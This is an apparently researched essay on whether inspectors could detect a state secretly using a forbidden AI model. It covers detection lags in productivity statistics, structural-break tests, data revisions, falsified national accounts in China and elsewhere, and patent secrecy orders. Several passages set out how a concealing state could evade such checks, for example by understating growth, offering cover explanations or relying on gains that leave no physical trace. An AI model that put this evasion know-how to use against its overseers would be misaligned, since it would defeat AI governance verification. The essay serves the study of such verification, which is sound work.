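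GDP also misses the time that AI saves at home. Fortune describes a study of the browsing data of 200,000 American households that found efficiency gains from generative AI. If a family plans a holiday in one evening instead of three, GDP does not record the two free evenings. These omissions might help explain why openly used AI is hard to see in productivity figures, but they would hide the effects of a secret model only if it did the same sort of work. GDP would still count extra ships or steel.

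### From a national technology to a secret project

An inspector who had only the American productivity figures could learn little from the speed-up since 2022 about whether the country had advanced AI. Labour hoarding and a shrinking workforce lead us to expect faster growth in output per hour, just as AI does, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A lack of acceleration in adjusted TFP would be equally poor evidence that the country had no AI, since the United States has a great deal of it. These conclusions apply to national figures and to the kind of AI Americans have used so far.

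A secret programme might be easier to see because it would be more concentrated. American AI use is spread thinly over offices in every industry, whereas a government might use a hidden model in just one. The gain would then stand out far more in that industry's figures than in the national ones. However, small differences between industries are weak evidence of such a programme. ANI reports that in the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annualised 2.2% in durable goods manufacturing and fell by 1.7% in nondurable goods.

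The inspector could not copy CSIS's method, which worked because researchers knew which industries use AI most. Nobody outside a secret programme would know which industries use its AI, so the inspector would have to search every industry for unusual results and would find some by chance.

Open and hidden AI also enter the accounts differently. When American firms buy chips and software, statisticians record them as capital, and part of what they contribute counts as the effect of more equipment. The whole contribution of unrecorded chips falls into TFP, so a hidden model could raise TFP more than an equally useful open one, provided that the state publishes honest output figures.

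Productivity gains would be harder to attribute to AI if its use were undeclared. American economists can consult Gallup's polls, records of conversations with Claude, and service companies that say they use AI to cover their workload, yet they still disagree about AI's contribution. A violator's managers would have orders to explain the gains some other way.

Weak effects in 2026 do not set a limit for a much stronger system. Korinek and McKelvey argue that human time and attention limited the gains from earlier technologies, such as computers and the internet, because those technologies helped people to work. An AI that replaces human labour over a wide range of tasks would escape that limit, and they think the resulting growth might appear abruptly in the headline statistics. A forbidden model might be such a system. If it still depended on people to check and apply its work, the American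 experience would be a better guide to its effects.

Forecasts that include gains from lawful AI could also hide part of the gain from a forbidden system. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, added an AI effect to its productivity projections for the first time. If another country's forecasters did the same and the lawful gains failed to arrive, a secret model could supply the missing growth, and the published figures would match the forecast.

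## How long does faster growth take to stand out?

Even if a state with a hidden AI published accurate figures and its economy began to grow faster, an inspector would have to wait for evidence, because output per hour rises more in some years than in others for reasons unrelated to AI. The detection lag is the time from the first use of the hidden AI to when an inspector can tell its effect from this ordinary variation.

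### Calculating the wait

The wait depends mainly on d, the lasting rise in annual growth, and s, the standard deviation of annual growth, or how far growth in a single year typically lies from its average. For the United States, *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found that s is about as large as the shifts in trend growth of the early 1970s and mid-1990s. Trend growth fell from about 3% a year to 1.5% in the first shift and returned to nearly 3% in the second, so s is about 1.5 percentage points. The paper's annual growth rates for 1990–2003 give a slightly lower figure, 1.3.

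Averaging growth over several years reduces the noise, because good and bad years partly cancel out. If yearly deviations are independent, the average over T years has a standard deviation of s/√T, so four years of data halve the noise and sixteen cut it to a quarter.

The analyst then sets an alarm level that noise alone would reach only 5% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, this level lies 1.645 × s/√T above the baseline. A true rise of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, since the measured average is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To sound the alarm 80% of the time, the true rise must be larger by another 0.84 × s/√T. Adding the two gives:

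d = 2.49 × s/√T, and therefore T = (2.49 × s/d)²

With s at 1.5, a lasting rise of one point takes (2.49 × 1.5/1)² ≈ 14 years to detect. Halving the rise quadruples the wait because d is squared.

| Lasting rise in annual growth | Wait if s = 1.5 | Wait if s = 1.3 | Wait if s = 1.5 and the baseline comes from 20 earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56 years | 42 years | never |
| 1 point | 14 years | 10 years | 46 years |
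| 2 points | 3.5 years | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 points | one annual reading | one annual reading | one annual reading |

The middle rows are probably the most relevant, unless the forbidden model is far stronger than earlier technologies. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, writes in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that technologies such as electricity and computers raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. A rise of that size takes 6 to 14 years to detect. Some AI enthusiasts predict a rise of 5 to 10 points, which nobody has observed across a whole economy.

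By the formula, the recent American speed-up, which Syverson puts at about 0.7 points a year since mid-2022, would take 28 years to stand out. After four years, noise alone would produce an average at least 0.7 points above the baseline about one time in six.

The last column of the table is longer because nobody knows the baseline exactly. An analyst has to estimate it from earlier years, which are just as noisy. If there are m earlier years, the formula becomes:

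1/T = (d/(2.49 × s))² − 1/m

When the baseline is estimated from 20 earlier years, the wait to detect a one-point rise grows from 14 years to 46. A rise smaller than about 0.8 points never reaches an 80% chance of detection, because later data cannot correct an error in the baseline. A 50-year baseline would shorten the one-point wait to 19 years, but only if trend growth had been constant, and it was not. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) gives average US growth of 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5% from then to 1996, 2.9% for the next ten years and 1.6% from then to 2022.

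The assumption of independent years is also optimistic, since slow years tend to cluster in recessions. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, found that the standard deviation of average annual growth in Canadian output per worker was 1.1 points over one year and 0.62 over four. If years were independent, the four-year figure would have been 0.55. Using 0.62 instead would make the waits in the table about a quarter longer, although some of the extra variation may reflect real changes in trend.

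Quarterly figures are too volatile to make faster growth stand out sooner. Kahn and Rich (2006), in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, calculated that annualised quarterly growth in US output per hour has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. Growth had been above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters since 1947.

### Gains that do not last, and gains that come late

The formula assumes that growth stays higher, but a one-off cost saving raises growth only while firms are adopting the model. If s is 1.5, a one-off gain spread evenly over five years must total about 8.4% (2.49 × 1.5 × √5) to have an 80% chance of detection. Cutting costs by 25% in an industry that produces 2% of GDP would bring a national gain of only 0.5%, too small to distinguish from normal variation. In the industry's own figures, the 25% gain would have at least an 80% chance of detection if the industry's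 growth normally varied by less than about 4.5 points from year to year.

The time given by the formula also starts when growth speeds up, which may be long after the state first uses the model. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam power took nearly 50 years to show in American productivity figures, and the electric motor and the combustion engine took about 25. These delays are long examples of the J-curve that Brynjolfsson describes, and a secret model used in ordinary industry would face some of the same delay.

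### Looking for a break of unknown date

An inspector would rarely know when a secret model went into use. Economists have a similar problem when they look for a structural break, a lasting change in the average growth rate as opposed to a passing fluctuation. Their basic tool is a test that the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960 for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one average to the whole period, then separate averages to the years before and after the date, and compares the errors:

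W = number of years × (S − S₀ − S₁)/(S₀ + S₁)

S is the sum of squared errors from the single average, and S₀ and S₁ are the sums from the two separate averages. Suppose growth over eight years is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4%. The single average is 2.5% and S is 10. If the analyst splits the series after the fourth year, S₀ and S₁ are 1 each, so W is 8 × (10 − 2)/2, or 32. A split after the second year gives a W of about 3.

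When the date is unknown, the analyst calculates W for every possible date and keeps the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold than a single W does. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out that threshold in 1993. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) applied such tests to American durable goods manufacturing. Van Norden reports that Hansen found a mid-1990s break about six years after it happened.

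These searches work poorly for recent breaks because they need enough data on both sides of the date. Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of the series, so in a 40-year record they don't look for breaks in the latest six years. Van Norden used simulated series with no break to test the effect of searching closer to the end. A test that should have given false alarms 5% of the time gave them 5.9% of the time with the usual exclusion, and 8.6% when he excluded only 5% at each end.

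Even a long record can give an uncertain answer. Edge and colleagues tested US nonfarm productivity from 1948 to 2003 for a single break. The chance of a result that strong without any break was about 10%, above the usual 5% threshold. But the period contained two large shifts in opposite directions, and a test for one break is badly suited to finding both.

Andrews later designed a test for a break in the most recent years. It compares the latest forecast errors with the errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. If growth in the last eight quarters missed the forecast by more than it did in 95% of earlier eight-quarter stretches, the analyst reports a break. The test cannot distinguish faster growth from more erratic growth, because both produce larger errors.

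Van Norden measured the test's speed on 5,000 artificial series for each case, modelled on Canadian output per worker. After five years, the test detected a rise in trend growth from 1.4% to 2.8% about 90% of the time, and a rise to 2.1% about 40% of the time. With the full-period Canadian deviation of 1.1 points, the formula gives similar chances of 88% and 41%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because he gave the artificial series the lower volatility of the years after 1987.

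### Running tests

An inspector might prefer a test that accumulates evidence each year. One common method, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total of how far growth is above or below the baseline plus a small allowance. If the total falls below zero, the inspector resets it to zero so that past slow years do not hide a new acceleration. The inspector raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

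The American acceleration of the 1990s shows how this works. The baseline is the 1.5% average of 1973–1995, and the allowance is 0.5 points, so only growth above 2% raises the total. With a limit of 4.3 and s at 1.5, noise alone would set off the alarm about once in 50 years. The growth rates come from the January 2004 edition of the data, as listed by Edge and colleagues.

| Year | Growth in output per hour | Running total |
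|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 1997 | 1.6% | 0.1 |
| 1998 | 2.6% | 0.7 |
| 1999 | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.8% | 2.2 |
| 2001 | 2.2% | 2.4 |
| 2002 | 4.8% | 5.2 |

The 2002 figure, the seventh since growth picked up, triggers the alarm. With these settings, the average delay is about eight years for a lasting rise of one point and about three and a half years for a rise of two points. A lower limit would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

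Forecasters do something similar when they adjust their view of the trend a little each year. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes their behaviour well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (this year's growth − old estimate)

One forecasting rule adds a fixed share of each forecast error to the previous estimate of trend growth. If the estimate was 1.5% and growth turns out to be 3.5%, the new estimate is 1.73%. After a lasting rise in growth, the rule takes nearly six years to close half the gap between the estimate and the new trend, and 13 years to close 80% of it. Raising that share to 22% closes half the gap in under three years, but the estimates then swing too much. With the higher share, the estimate rose 1.7 percentage points from 1995 to 2004, while published forecasts rose only about one point.

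### The slowdown of 1973 and the acceleration of 1995

Both American shifts were about 1.5 points, and the formula gives a wait of 6.2 years for a shift of that size. The President's Council of Economic Advisers assumed trend growth of 2.8% a year in 1970, cut this to 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977, and reached 1.5% only in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to appreciate the full size of the slowdown. According to Kahn and Rich, the delay led policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and to keep interest rates too low, which contributed to the double-digit inflation of the 1970s.

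Economists took about as long to recognize the acceleration. The Congressional Budget Office lowered its forecast of long-run growth from 1.3% in 1995 to 1.2% in 1997, although the speed-up had already begun, then raised it to 1.8% in 1999 and 2.3% in 2000. The economist Robert Gordon, who had attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle, raised his forecast from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.5% in 2003. According to Kahn and Rich, most economists waited until the 2001 recession, when productivity kept rising, to accept that the faster growth would last.

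These delays come close to the formula's answer, but they had other causes too. Errors in the early figures hid the 1990s acceleration, and few of the economists relied on formal tests. An inspector with good data and a good test might have noticed the change somewhat sooner. But the inspector would be studying a foreign economy whose government had a motive to mislead.

Kahn and Rich tried to detect shifts in productivity growth sooner by adding other data series. In the long run, hourly pay and consumer spending per hour worked should grow at the same rate as output per hour, because technical progress drives all three. Kahn and Rich look for this common trend with a regime-switching model of the same type as the San Francisco Fed's. The trend grows by about 2.9% a year in the high-growth state and 1.3% in the low-growth state. An earlier conference paper, *Tracking the new economy*, had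 found that productivity data alone gave insufficient evidence of such shifts. Adding share prices, which might be expected to react first, made the model's assessments more volatile.

The model would have given a first sign of the 1990s acceleration within a year and a conclusive one within two, using only the data available at the time. Economists took far longer, but Kahn and Rich built the model afterward, when they already knew about the acceleration. Van Norden also objects that the model assumes any change in trend must be a return to past growth patterns. Growth of 6% from a hidden AI would fit neither of the model's two states.

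The model had mixed results on the next shift, which was a fairer test. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich put the probability that the economy was in the low-growth state below 5%, but economists now date the start of a long slow period to about 2005. Van Norden reports that the model's probability of low growth in early 2006 rose from well under 10% in estimates made in September 2006 to over 95% in December 2008, then fell below 60% in the next 15 months. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* nevertheless credits the model with detecting the slowdown within two years, because the August 2007 data gave nearly the same picture as later data.

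With figures up to the third quarter of 2024, the same Cleveland Fed paper put the probability of high growth at 41%, so the model's result was still inconclusive after almost five years of faster productivity growth.

### How often growth speeds up without a hidden AI

Once a test has separated faster growth from noise, the inspector also needs to know how often growth accelerates for ordinary reasons. In *Growth Accelerations*, Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005) counted such episodes around the world. They required growth in GDP per head to rise by at least 2 percentage points and to average at least 3.5% a year over eight years. Output also had to exceed its earlier peak, which ruled out recoveries from a slump.

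They found 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992, long before any AI could have caused them. There were 2,998 country-years in which one could have started, so a country had about a 2.8% chance of starting one in any given year, or about 25% over a decade. An inspector who watched 30 typical countries for ten years should expect to see seven or eight. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, and output ended almost 40% higher than it would otherwise have been.

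Rich countries had fewer accelerations than poor ones over the whole period. The annual rate of accelerations was 2.3% in Europe and 4.9% in Asia. The base rate for a wealthy state with the means to train a forbidden model may therefore be lower than the average. It also depends on how long faster growth must last to count as an acceleration. A five-year minimum would raise the count to 125, and a ten-year minimum would lower it to 37.

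The inspector could not easily dismiss these episodes by finding a known cause. Hausmann and colleagues found that the vast majority were unrelated to standard explanations, such as a change of government or economic reform, and that most reforms did not lead to an acceleration. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the analysis and found that its results were fragile to changes in the sample or the measures. This casts doubt on the few causes that Hausmann and colleagues did identify. The base rate is somewhat more reliable. Hausmann and colleagues could check 53 episodes against World Bank data, and 40 appeared there too, although the start dates of five of those differed by more than two years.

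### False alarms from many tests

Searching every industry for signs of a hidden AI would produce many false alarms. Ten countries with 20 series each, such as productivity in separate industries, patents and exports, make 200 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the search will produce ten on average even if no hidden AI exists. If the series are independent, the chance of no false alarms is less than 1 in 20,000.

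Now suppose that a hidden AI affects one of the 200 series, and the test on that series has an 80% chance of raising an alarm. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16, which is fairly strong evidence for a single test. But the odds that any given series is the affected one start at 1 to 199. An alarm raises them to 16 to 199, a probability of about 7%.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 independent tests near 5%, each test must have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 4,000. This raises the multiplier in the formula from 2.49 to 4.32 and makes every wait about three times as long. With s at 1.5 and a known baseline, a one-point rise would take 42 years to detect and a two-point rise more than ten. A five-point rise would be detectable by the second annual reading.

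Van Norden ran hundreds of tests on Canadian productivity figures, checking every quarterly edition from 1990 to 2009 for breaks at many dates. He found apparent breaks in 1991, 1996, 2001, 2006 and 2008. After he corrected for searching over many dates, only the 2001 and 2008 breaks remained significant. Both came during recessions, when productivity often falls temporarily. False alarms of this kind would also tend to appear in different countries at the same time, because a world recession or recovery affects many countries' figures.

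An analyst can also run extra tests without noticing, by changing the method after seeing the data. Syverson found that American sectors that used more AI had increased their contribution to productivity growth more, but the link was weak enough to be chance. When he left out retail, where productivity had accelerated despite little use of AI, the link became more than twice as strong. He warns that this puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice". An inspector who already suspected a state would be tempted to make many such choices.

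Other evidence can reduce the number of series an inspector has to test. If an informant reports that the government has put a secret model into its shipyards, the inspector needs to examine only the shipyards' figures. The inspector would then have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% gain over five years if the yards' productivity growth normally varied by up to 4.5 percentage points a year. If the shipyards were one of 200 series being tested, growth could vary by only 2.6 points for the same chance of detection.

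## What if the national figures are late, revised or false?

The waits calculated above are for an inspector who receives an accurate figure at the end of every year. Real figures arrive late, and statistics offices keep revising them. Some governments also falsify figures or stop publishing them.

### From first estimate to settled figure

A revision is a statistics office's correction to a figure it has already published. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics issues three estimates of each quarter's productivity growth in a little over four months, and it may change the figure again for years afterwards. *How Large are Long-run Revisions to Estimates of U.S. Labor Productivity Growth?* (2024), by Bureau economists Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, sets out the timetable.

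| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 40 days of the quarter's end | Preliminary estimate, based partly on projections |
| 30 days later | First revised estimate |
| 60 days after that | Second revised estimate |
| Every year | Statisticians correct output for recent years (three until 2018, five since) and match employment to a fuller count of jobs |
| About every five years | Statisticians revise the whole output series, sometimes with a new definition of output |

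Growth figures took about five years to settle, and by then they differed from the first estimate by an average of about 1.7 percentage points, up or down. A band 4.7 points wide contained the settled figure 70% of the time. Centred on the first estimate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, that band would run from roughly 1% to 6%.

Early productivity figures are less reliable than early figures for output or employment. *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2016) gives two reasons. Productivity growth usually varies less than output growth, so errors matter more, and corrections to output and inputs often fail to cancel out. For example, a bakery that first reports 5% more loaves from 3% more hours has a productivity gain of about 2%. If a recount cuts the rise in loaves to 4%, that gain halves.

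Official productivity figures can change weeks after they are confirmed. On 29 January 2026 the Bureau confirmed that productivity had grown at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, in a report delayed by a 43-day government shutdown (The Business Times, *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*). In March the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in that quarter and the five before it but left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth (BLS, 2026). CME Group puts the resulting growth for all of 2025 at 2.2%, half a point below Brynjolfsson's calculation.

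The Bureau cut its productivity estimate for the first quarter of 2026 after the GDP growth figure fell from 2.0% to 1.6%, Quartz (2026) reported. It raised its second-quarter estimate because of stronger output growth, according to ANI.

An inspector should expect a surprisingly high first estimate of productivity growth to be revised down. The Atlanta Fed (2015) cites the economist Borağan Aruoba, who found that high initial estimates of annual growth tend to be lowered later and low ones raised. The quarterly figures that Glaser and colleagues studied fit this pattern, though chance could explain the result. On average, the settled rate in those figures was 0.08 percentage points plus 0.82 times the first estimate, so a first estimate of 3.6% would become about 3.0%.

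First estimates are especially poor when the economy changes course, because statisticians fill gaps in the data with models and past trends. The largest downward corrections came in the recession of 2008–2009. Past trends would not predict a sudden gain from a hidden AI either, so the first estimates might miss part of it.

Averages over many years are safer to rely on than quarterly figures. In 2013 American statisticians began counting research and development and artistic works as investment, and therefore as output. This raised GDP for 2011 by 3.1% and changed productivity growth in single quarters by as much as 2.7 percentage points, but it added only 0.15 points a year to average productivity growth over 1995–2011.

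Even perfect data would leave most of the uncertainty about trend productivity growth. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, found that revisions and late publication make the trend harder to judge, but that growth in later years changes economists' estimates of it more. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated underlying TFP growth in 2010 at 1.2%, then raised the estimate to about 3% in 2021. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 had stayed near 3% throughout, but the Office had changed its view of how much of that growth reflected the business cycle. An inspector's baseline could change in the same way a decade after the event.

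### How accounting produced a boom in Ireland

In March 2016 Ireland's statistics office put the country's 2015 growth at 7.8%, and in July it raised the figure to 26.3%, according to eolas Magazine. Any of the tests in the previous section would have flagged the jump immediately, but it involved no hidden technology and hardly any new production in Ireland.

*Irish GDP Growth in 2015* (Khder, Montornès and Ragache, 2020) traces that growth to a few multinational companies that moved about €300 billion of existing intangible assets, such as patents and software, to their Irish subsidiaries. Ireland's tax rules made the move attractive. For example, an Irish subsidiary might acquire the design of a smartphone, hire a factory in a second country to make the phone, and sell it in a third. The phone never enters Ireland, but the Irish company owns it until the sale. National accountants therefore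 record an Irish export and count the profit in Irish GDP, although the factory does the same work as before.

The OECD (2016) defended this treatment because control of the assets appeared to have moved to Ireland along with legal ownership. It also advised readers to look at other measures, which grew far more slowly.

| Measure | Growth in 2015, at current prices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 32.4% | OECD |
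| Goods exports, counted by ownership | 75% | Khder and colleagues |
| Goods exports that crossed the Irish border | 21% | Khder and colleagues |
| Net national income (GDP plus net income from abroad, minus depreciation) | 6.4% | OECD |
| Household disposable income | 5.3% | OECD |

Employment did not jump either. An inspector could not have ruled out a hidden AI from that alone, because it could also raise output without more workers or machines. The border records are more useful, because if a secret model had made Irish factories more productive, the extra goods would have had to leave the country by ship or plane. This check would not work for a software company, whose exports pass through no port.

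Ireland's statisticians explained the jump in GDP gradually and never in full, because confidentiality rules protect the companies that supply the data. Such rules can make an honest state look evasive, and they can also give a dishonest state an excuse to withhold information.

The jump was so large partly because Ireland is small. Its GDP rose by €67 billion in 2015. The same sum would have added about 0.4% to an economy the size of the United States, as much as the 100,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would add. In a large country, an ordinary transfer of patents could therefore produce or mask a gain of the size an inspector is looking for.

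### Figures that officials inflate

Chinese local officials are rewarded for meeting growth targets, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The National Bureau of Statistics knows this and corrects local figures before it calculates national GDP. Since the mid-2000s, the provinces' totals have added up to about 5% more than the national figure. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Chen, Chen and colleagues asked whether the corrections were large enough.

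In 2007, the value added reported in a survey of larger industrial firms exceeded the national figure for all industry, even though the survey left out small firms and the self-employed. The national statisticians must therefore have reduced the survey figures. For later years, researchers had to estimate value added from the firms' sales, and the total was again impossibly high in 2012 and 2013.

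They then estimated true growth in two ways. The first used value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between their sales and their purchases. They compared the tax growth that the statistics bureau reported with the revenue growth that the tax authority reported, and adjusted GDP for the difference. The bureau's corrections appeared accurate until 2007–2008 and too small afterwards. By this method, growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate.

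For the second method, they measured the relationship before 2008 between local GDP and electricity use, rail freight, national tax revenue, trade and satellite readings of night lights, then used it to predict GDP after 2008. The predictions also suggested that the official corrections were too small, and the two methods gave similar adjustments across provinces. This agreement makes exaggeration a more likely explanation than a fault in one method. However, an economy that shifts from steel to services needs less electricity and freight for each yuan of output, so the second method could make its official growth look exaggerated even if it were accurate.

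Independent estimates of China's recent growth differ widely. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs and Citigroup matched the official 5% for 2024, while the research firm Rhodium Group estimated 2.8%. That gap of 2.2 percentage points is larger than the increase in growth that electricity or computers brought to the United States.

Other governments exaggerate too. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with night lights in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 (Becker Friedman Institute). For the same increase in light, authoritarian governments claimed more growth than others, even after he allowed for many other differences between countries. He concluded that they overstate annual growth by about 35%, so a true 2% becomes a reported 2.7%. An inspector would need to know whether one government lied in one year, and an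 average over so many cases cannot show that.

A government can also withhold a figure instead of falsifying it. China suspended its consumer confidence measure in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and its youth unemployment rate later that year, after it reached 21.3%. Feng and Douglas (2025), in *How Bad Is China's Economy?*, reported that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data series, including land sales, cremations and soy sauce production. When asked why one unemployment figure had disappeared, the statistics bureau said only that the ministry responsible had stopped sharing it, according to The Living Library.

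Losing industry-level data would hurt an inspector most, because a gain concentrated in a few industries is easiest to see there. Slashdot's *The Growing Problem With China's Unreliable Numbers* reports that China stopped breaking down fixed investment by sector in 2018. But a missing series is poor evidence of a hidden AI. China withdrew many of these series as its economy weakened, so a series is about as likely to disappear without a hidden AI as with one, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

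### Would the same checks catch understatement?

A state with a hidden AI would probably understate its output so that its growth looked ordinary. There are hints that governments adjust their figures downward when it benefits them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an early version of the same study, found that exaggeration increased after countries became ineligible for foreign aid, possibly because their governments no longer benefited from looking poor. In the mid-1990s, Chinese provinces together also reported 4 to 6% less output than the national total, though the gap alone does not show whether officials hid output or failed to count it.

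A government could hide the one-off gain of 0.5% from the earlier example by understating annual growth by 0.1 percentage points for five years. Chen and colleagues estimated an error 18 times as large in China's growth figures, and economists still dispute their estimate.

Comparing output with tax revenue is better at detecting overstated output than understated output. A province that invents output collects no tax on it, so its tax revenue falls short of what its output figures imply. A shipyard that hides output can also underreport its tax, so the two low figures are consistent. Exports are harder to hide because trading partners keep their own records.

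Night lights can even make a false growth figure look more credible than the true one. Suppose a country's lights, electricity use and freight have grown at the pace that normally goes with 3% growth, while a hidden AI has raised true growth to 5% by helping the same factories waste less. A false report of 3% would match the lights, whereas an accurate report of 5% would make the government look like one of the autocracies that exaggerate their growth.

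Physical indicators work better when the AI increases the quantity of goods. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly trusted electricity use, rail freight and bank loans more than the GDP figures of the province he ran. Economists also use cinema takings and the operating rates of cement factories as substitutes, according to Feng and Douglas. If shipyards build 25% more ships of the same kind, they need about 25% more steel delivered. Rising steel deliveries with flat reported output would suggest hidden production, though the cause might be a secret naval order rather than AI.

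Gains in software and research leave almost no physical trace, because a better program or a better idea in chemistry requires no extra trains or lighting. Even the computers are hard to detect in national electricity totals. At the rate given in *How to Catch a GPU*, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would draw about 100 megawatts, or 0.01% of the load in a country that uses 1,000 gigawatts on average, roughly China's scale.

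Even honest statisticians would miss many of these gains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government and most non-profit organisations out of its main productivity measure because, as Glaser and colleagues explain, statisticians estimate those sectors' output mainly from their inputs. If a government laboratory used a secret model to make twice as many discoveries on the same budget, its measured output would not change.

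### Rebuilding the Soviet economy from outside

The CIA estimated Soviet output from the 1950s until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the longest test of whether outsiders can estimate a secretive country's output. Its analysts built on the economist Abram Bergson's methods. They collected Soviet figures for physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, and weighted each product by the labour and capital it took to make. They avoided official totals in roubles because Soviet prices hid inflation and did not reflect costs.

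This approach depended on Soviet physical figures being roughly true. Managers padded their reports to meet targets, but planners needed usable numbers to run the economy. Historians working in the Soviet archives after 1991 found that the leaders had largely relied on the same figures they published. A state concealing one AI project would have less need for honest public statistics, because it could give the true figures for a few factories to a small group of officials.

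The CIA did fairly well at tracking changes in Soviet growth. Its estimates fell from between 5% and 6% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s, a slowdown that Soviet leaders later acknowledged. Official Soviet totals were much less realistic. In 1987 the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin calculated that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, while the official figures implied growth of more than eightyfold.

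The agency was less successful at estimating the size of the economy. In the 1980s it put Soviet output at more than half of America's, while critics such as Igor Birman and Anders Åslund thought a third or less was closer to the truth. A constant error would matter little to an inspector looking only for a change in growth. The Soviet slowdown also lasted for decades, so analysts had far more time to recognise it than an inspector would have.

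The CIA's estimates of military production are a closer parallel to the problem of a hidden AI. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%. It did so because new information about rouble prices showed that Soviet factories used far more resources to make each weapon than analysts had assumed, not because it had discovered twice as many weapons. Satellites had let analysts count submarines and missiles, but not measure the labour and materials used to build them. An inspector who suspected a hidden AI in a shipyard would face the same difficulty, since counting the ships would not reveal how many hours of work each one took. A 25% gain in the yard's productivity would be much smaller than the error the CIA corrected in 1976.

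## Would patents and scientific papers reveal it sooner?

An inspector can read patents and scientific papers without relying on a foreign statistics office. A discovery may take years to raise output per hour, but its owner can apply for a patent or post a paper as soon as the experiment works. If a hidden AI speeds up research, patents and papers might therefore show the effect before economic data do, provided the state publishes what the AI finds.

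### How long a patent takes to prove its worth

Suppose a secret model designs a better battery material, and a state-owned company applies for a patent on it in January 2030. Most patent offices publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so outsiders could read about the material in July 2031. But in the United States, an applicant who certifies that it will not file abroad can ask the patent office to publish nothing until it grants the patent.

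Patents can take years to grant. The US patent office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025 (USPTO, 2026). It reported that 776,995 applications were still unexamined in April 2026, about 20 months' worth at that rate.

A published patent application shows only that somebody claims an invention. Economists usually judge the invention's importance by counting how often later patents cite it, and the applications for most of those patents also stay secret for their first 18 months.

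| Stage | Delay | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Company files | none | January 2030 |
| Office publishes the application | 18 months | July 2031 |
| A rival reads it and files a patent that cites it | about a year | July 2032 |
| Office publishes the rival's application | 18 months | January 2034 |
| Analysts have five years of citations to count | five years from the first publication | July 2036 |

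If a discovery takes five years to reach the economy, as in the earlier example, the company would already be selling the batteries by 2036. The number of patent applications is available much earlier, after 18 months, but it is a poor guide to how much a country is inventing.

### Inventions that never become public

The US government can also keep a patent application secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can impose a secrecy order on an application they consider dangerous to national security, even if a private inventor wrote it without government money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest orders only prohibit export, while the strictest classify the application and forbid all disclosure. The patent office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while an order is in force (Federal Register, 2025).

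The yearly figures up to 2024 come from the patent office, by way of Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 (unofficial) | 102 | 30 | 6,543 |

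The 2025 row is less certain because it comes from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article evidently updated since then. However, *Your patent sucks*, a talk on patents, gives the same total, and the row agrees arithmetically with the official figure for 2024.

New patent secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, and those requested by the Navy rose from 55 to 168. An inspector looking for a secret American programme would have called this an anomaly but could hardly have explained it. Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria for imposing orders, so outsiders do not know what the criteria cover. The number fell back in 2025, if that year's figure is right, also without explanation.

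Even in 2024, secrecy orders affected only about one in 1,300 new US patent applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) put the usual number at about 50 a year, which fits 2020 and 2021 but not the years since. The orders matter more to an inspector than their number suggests, because they would hide the military inventions for which a state might want a forbidden model.

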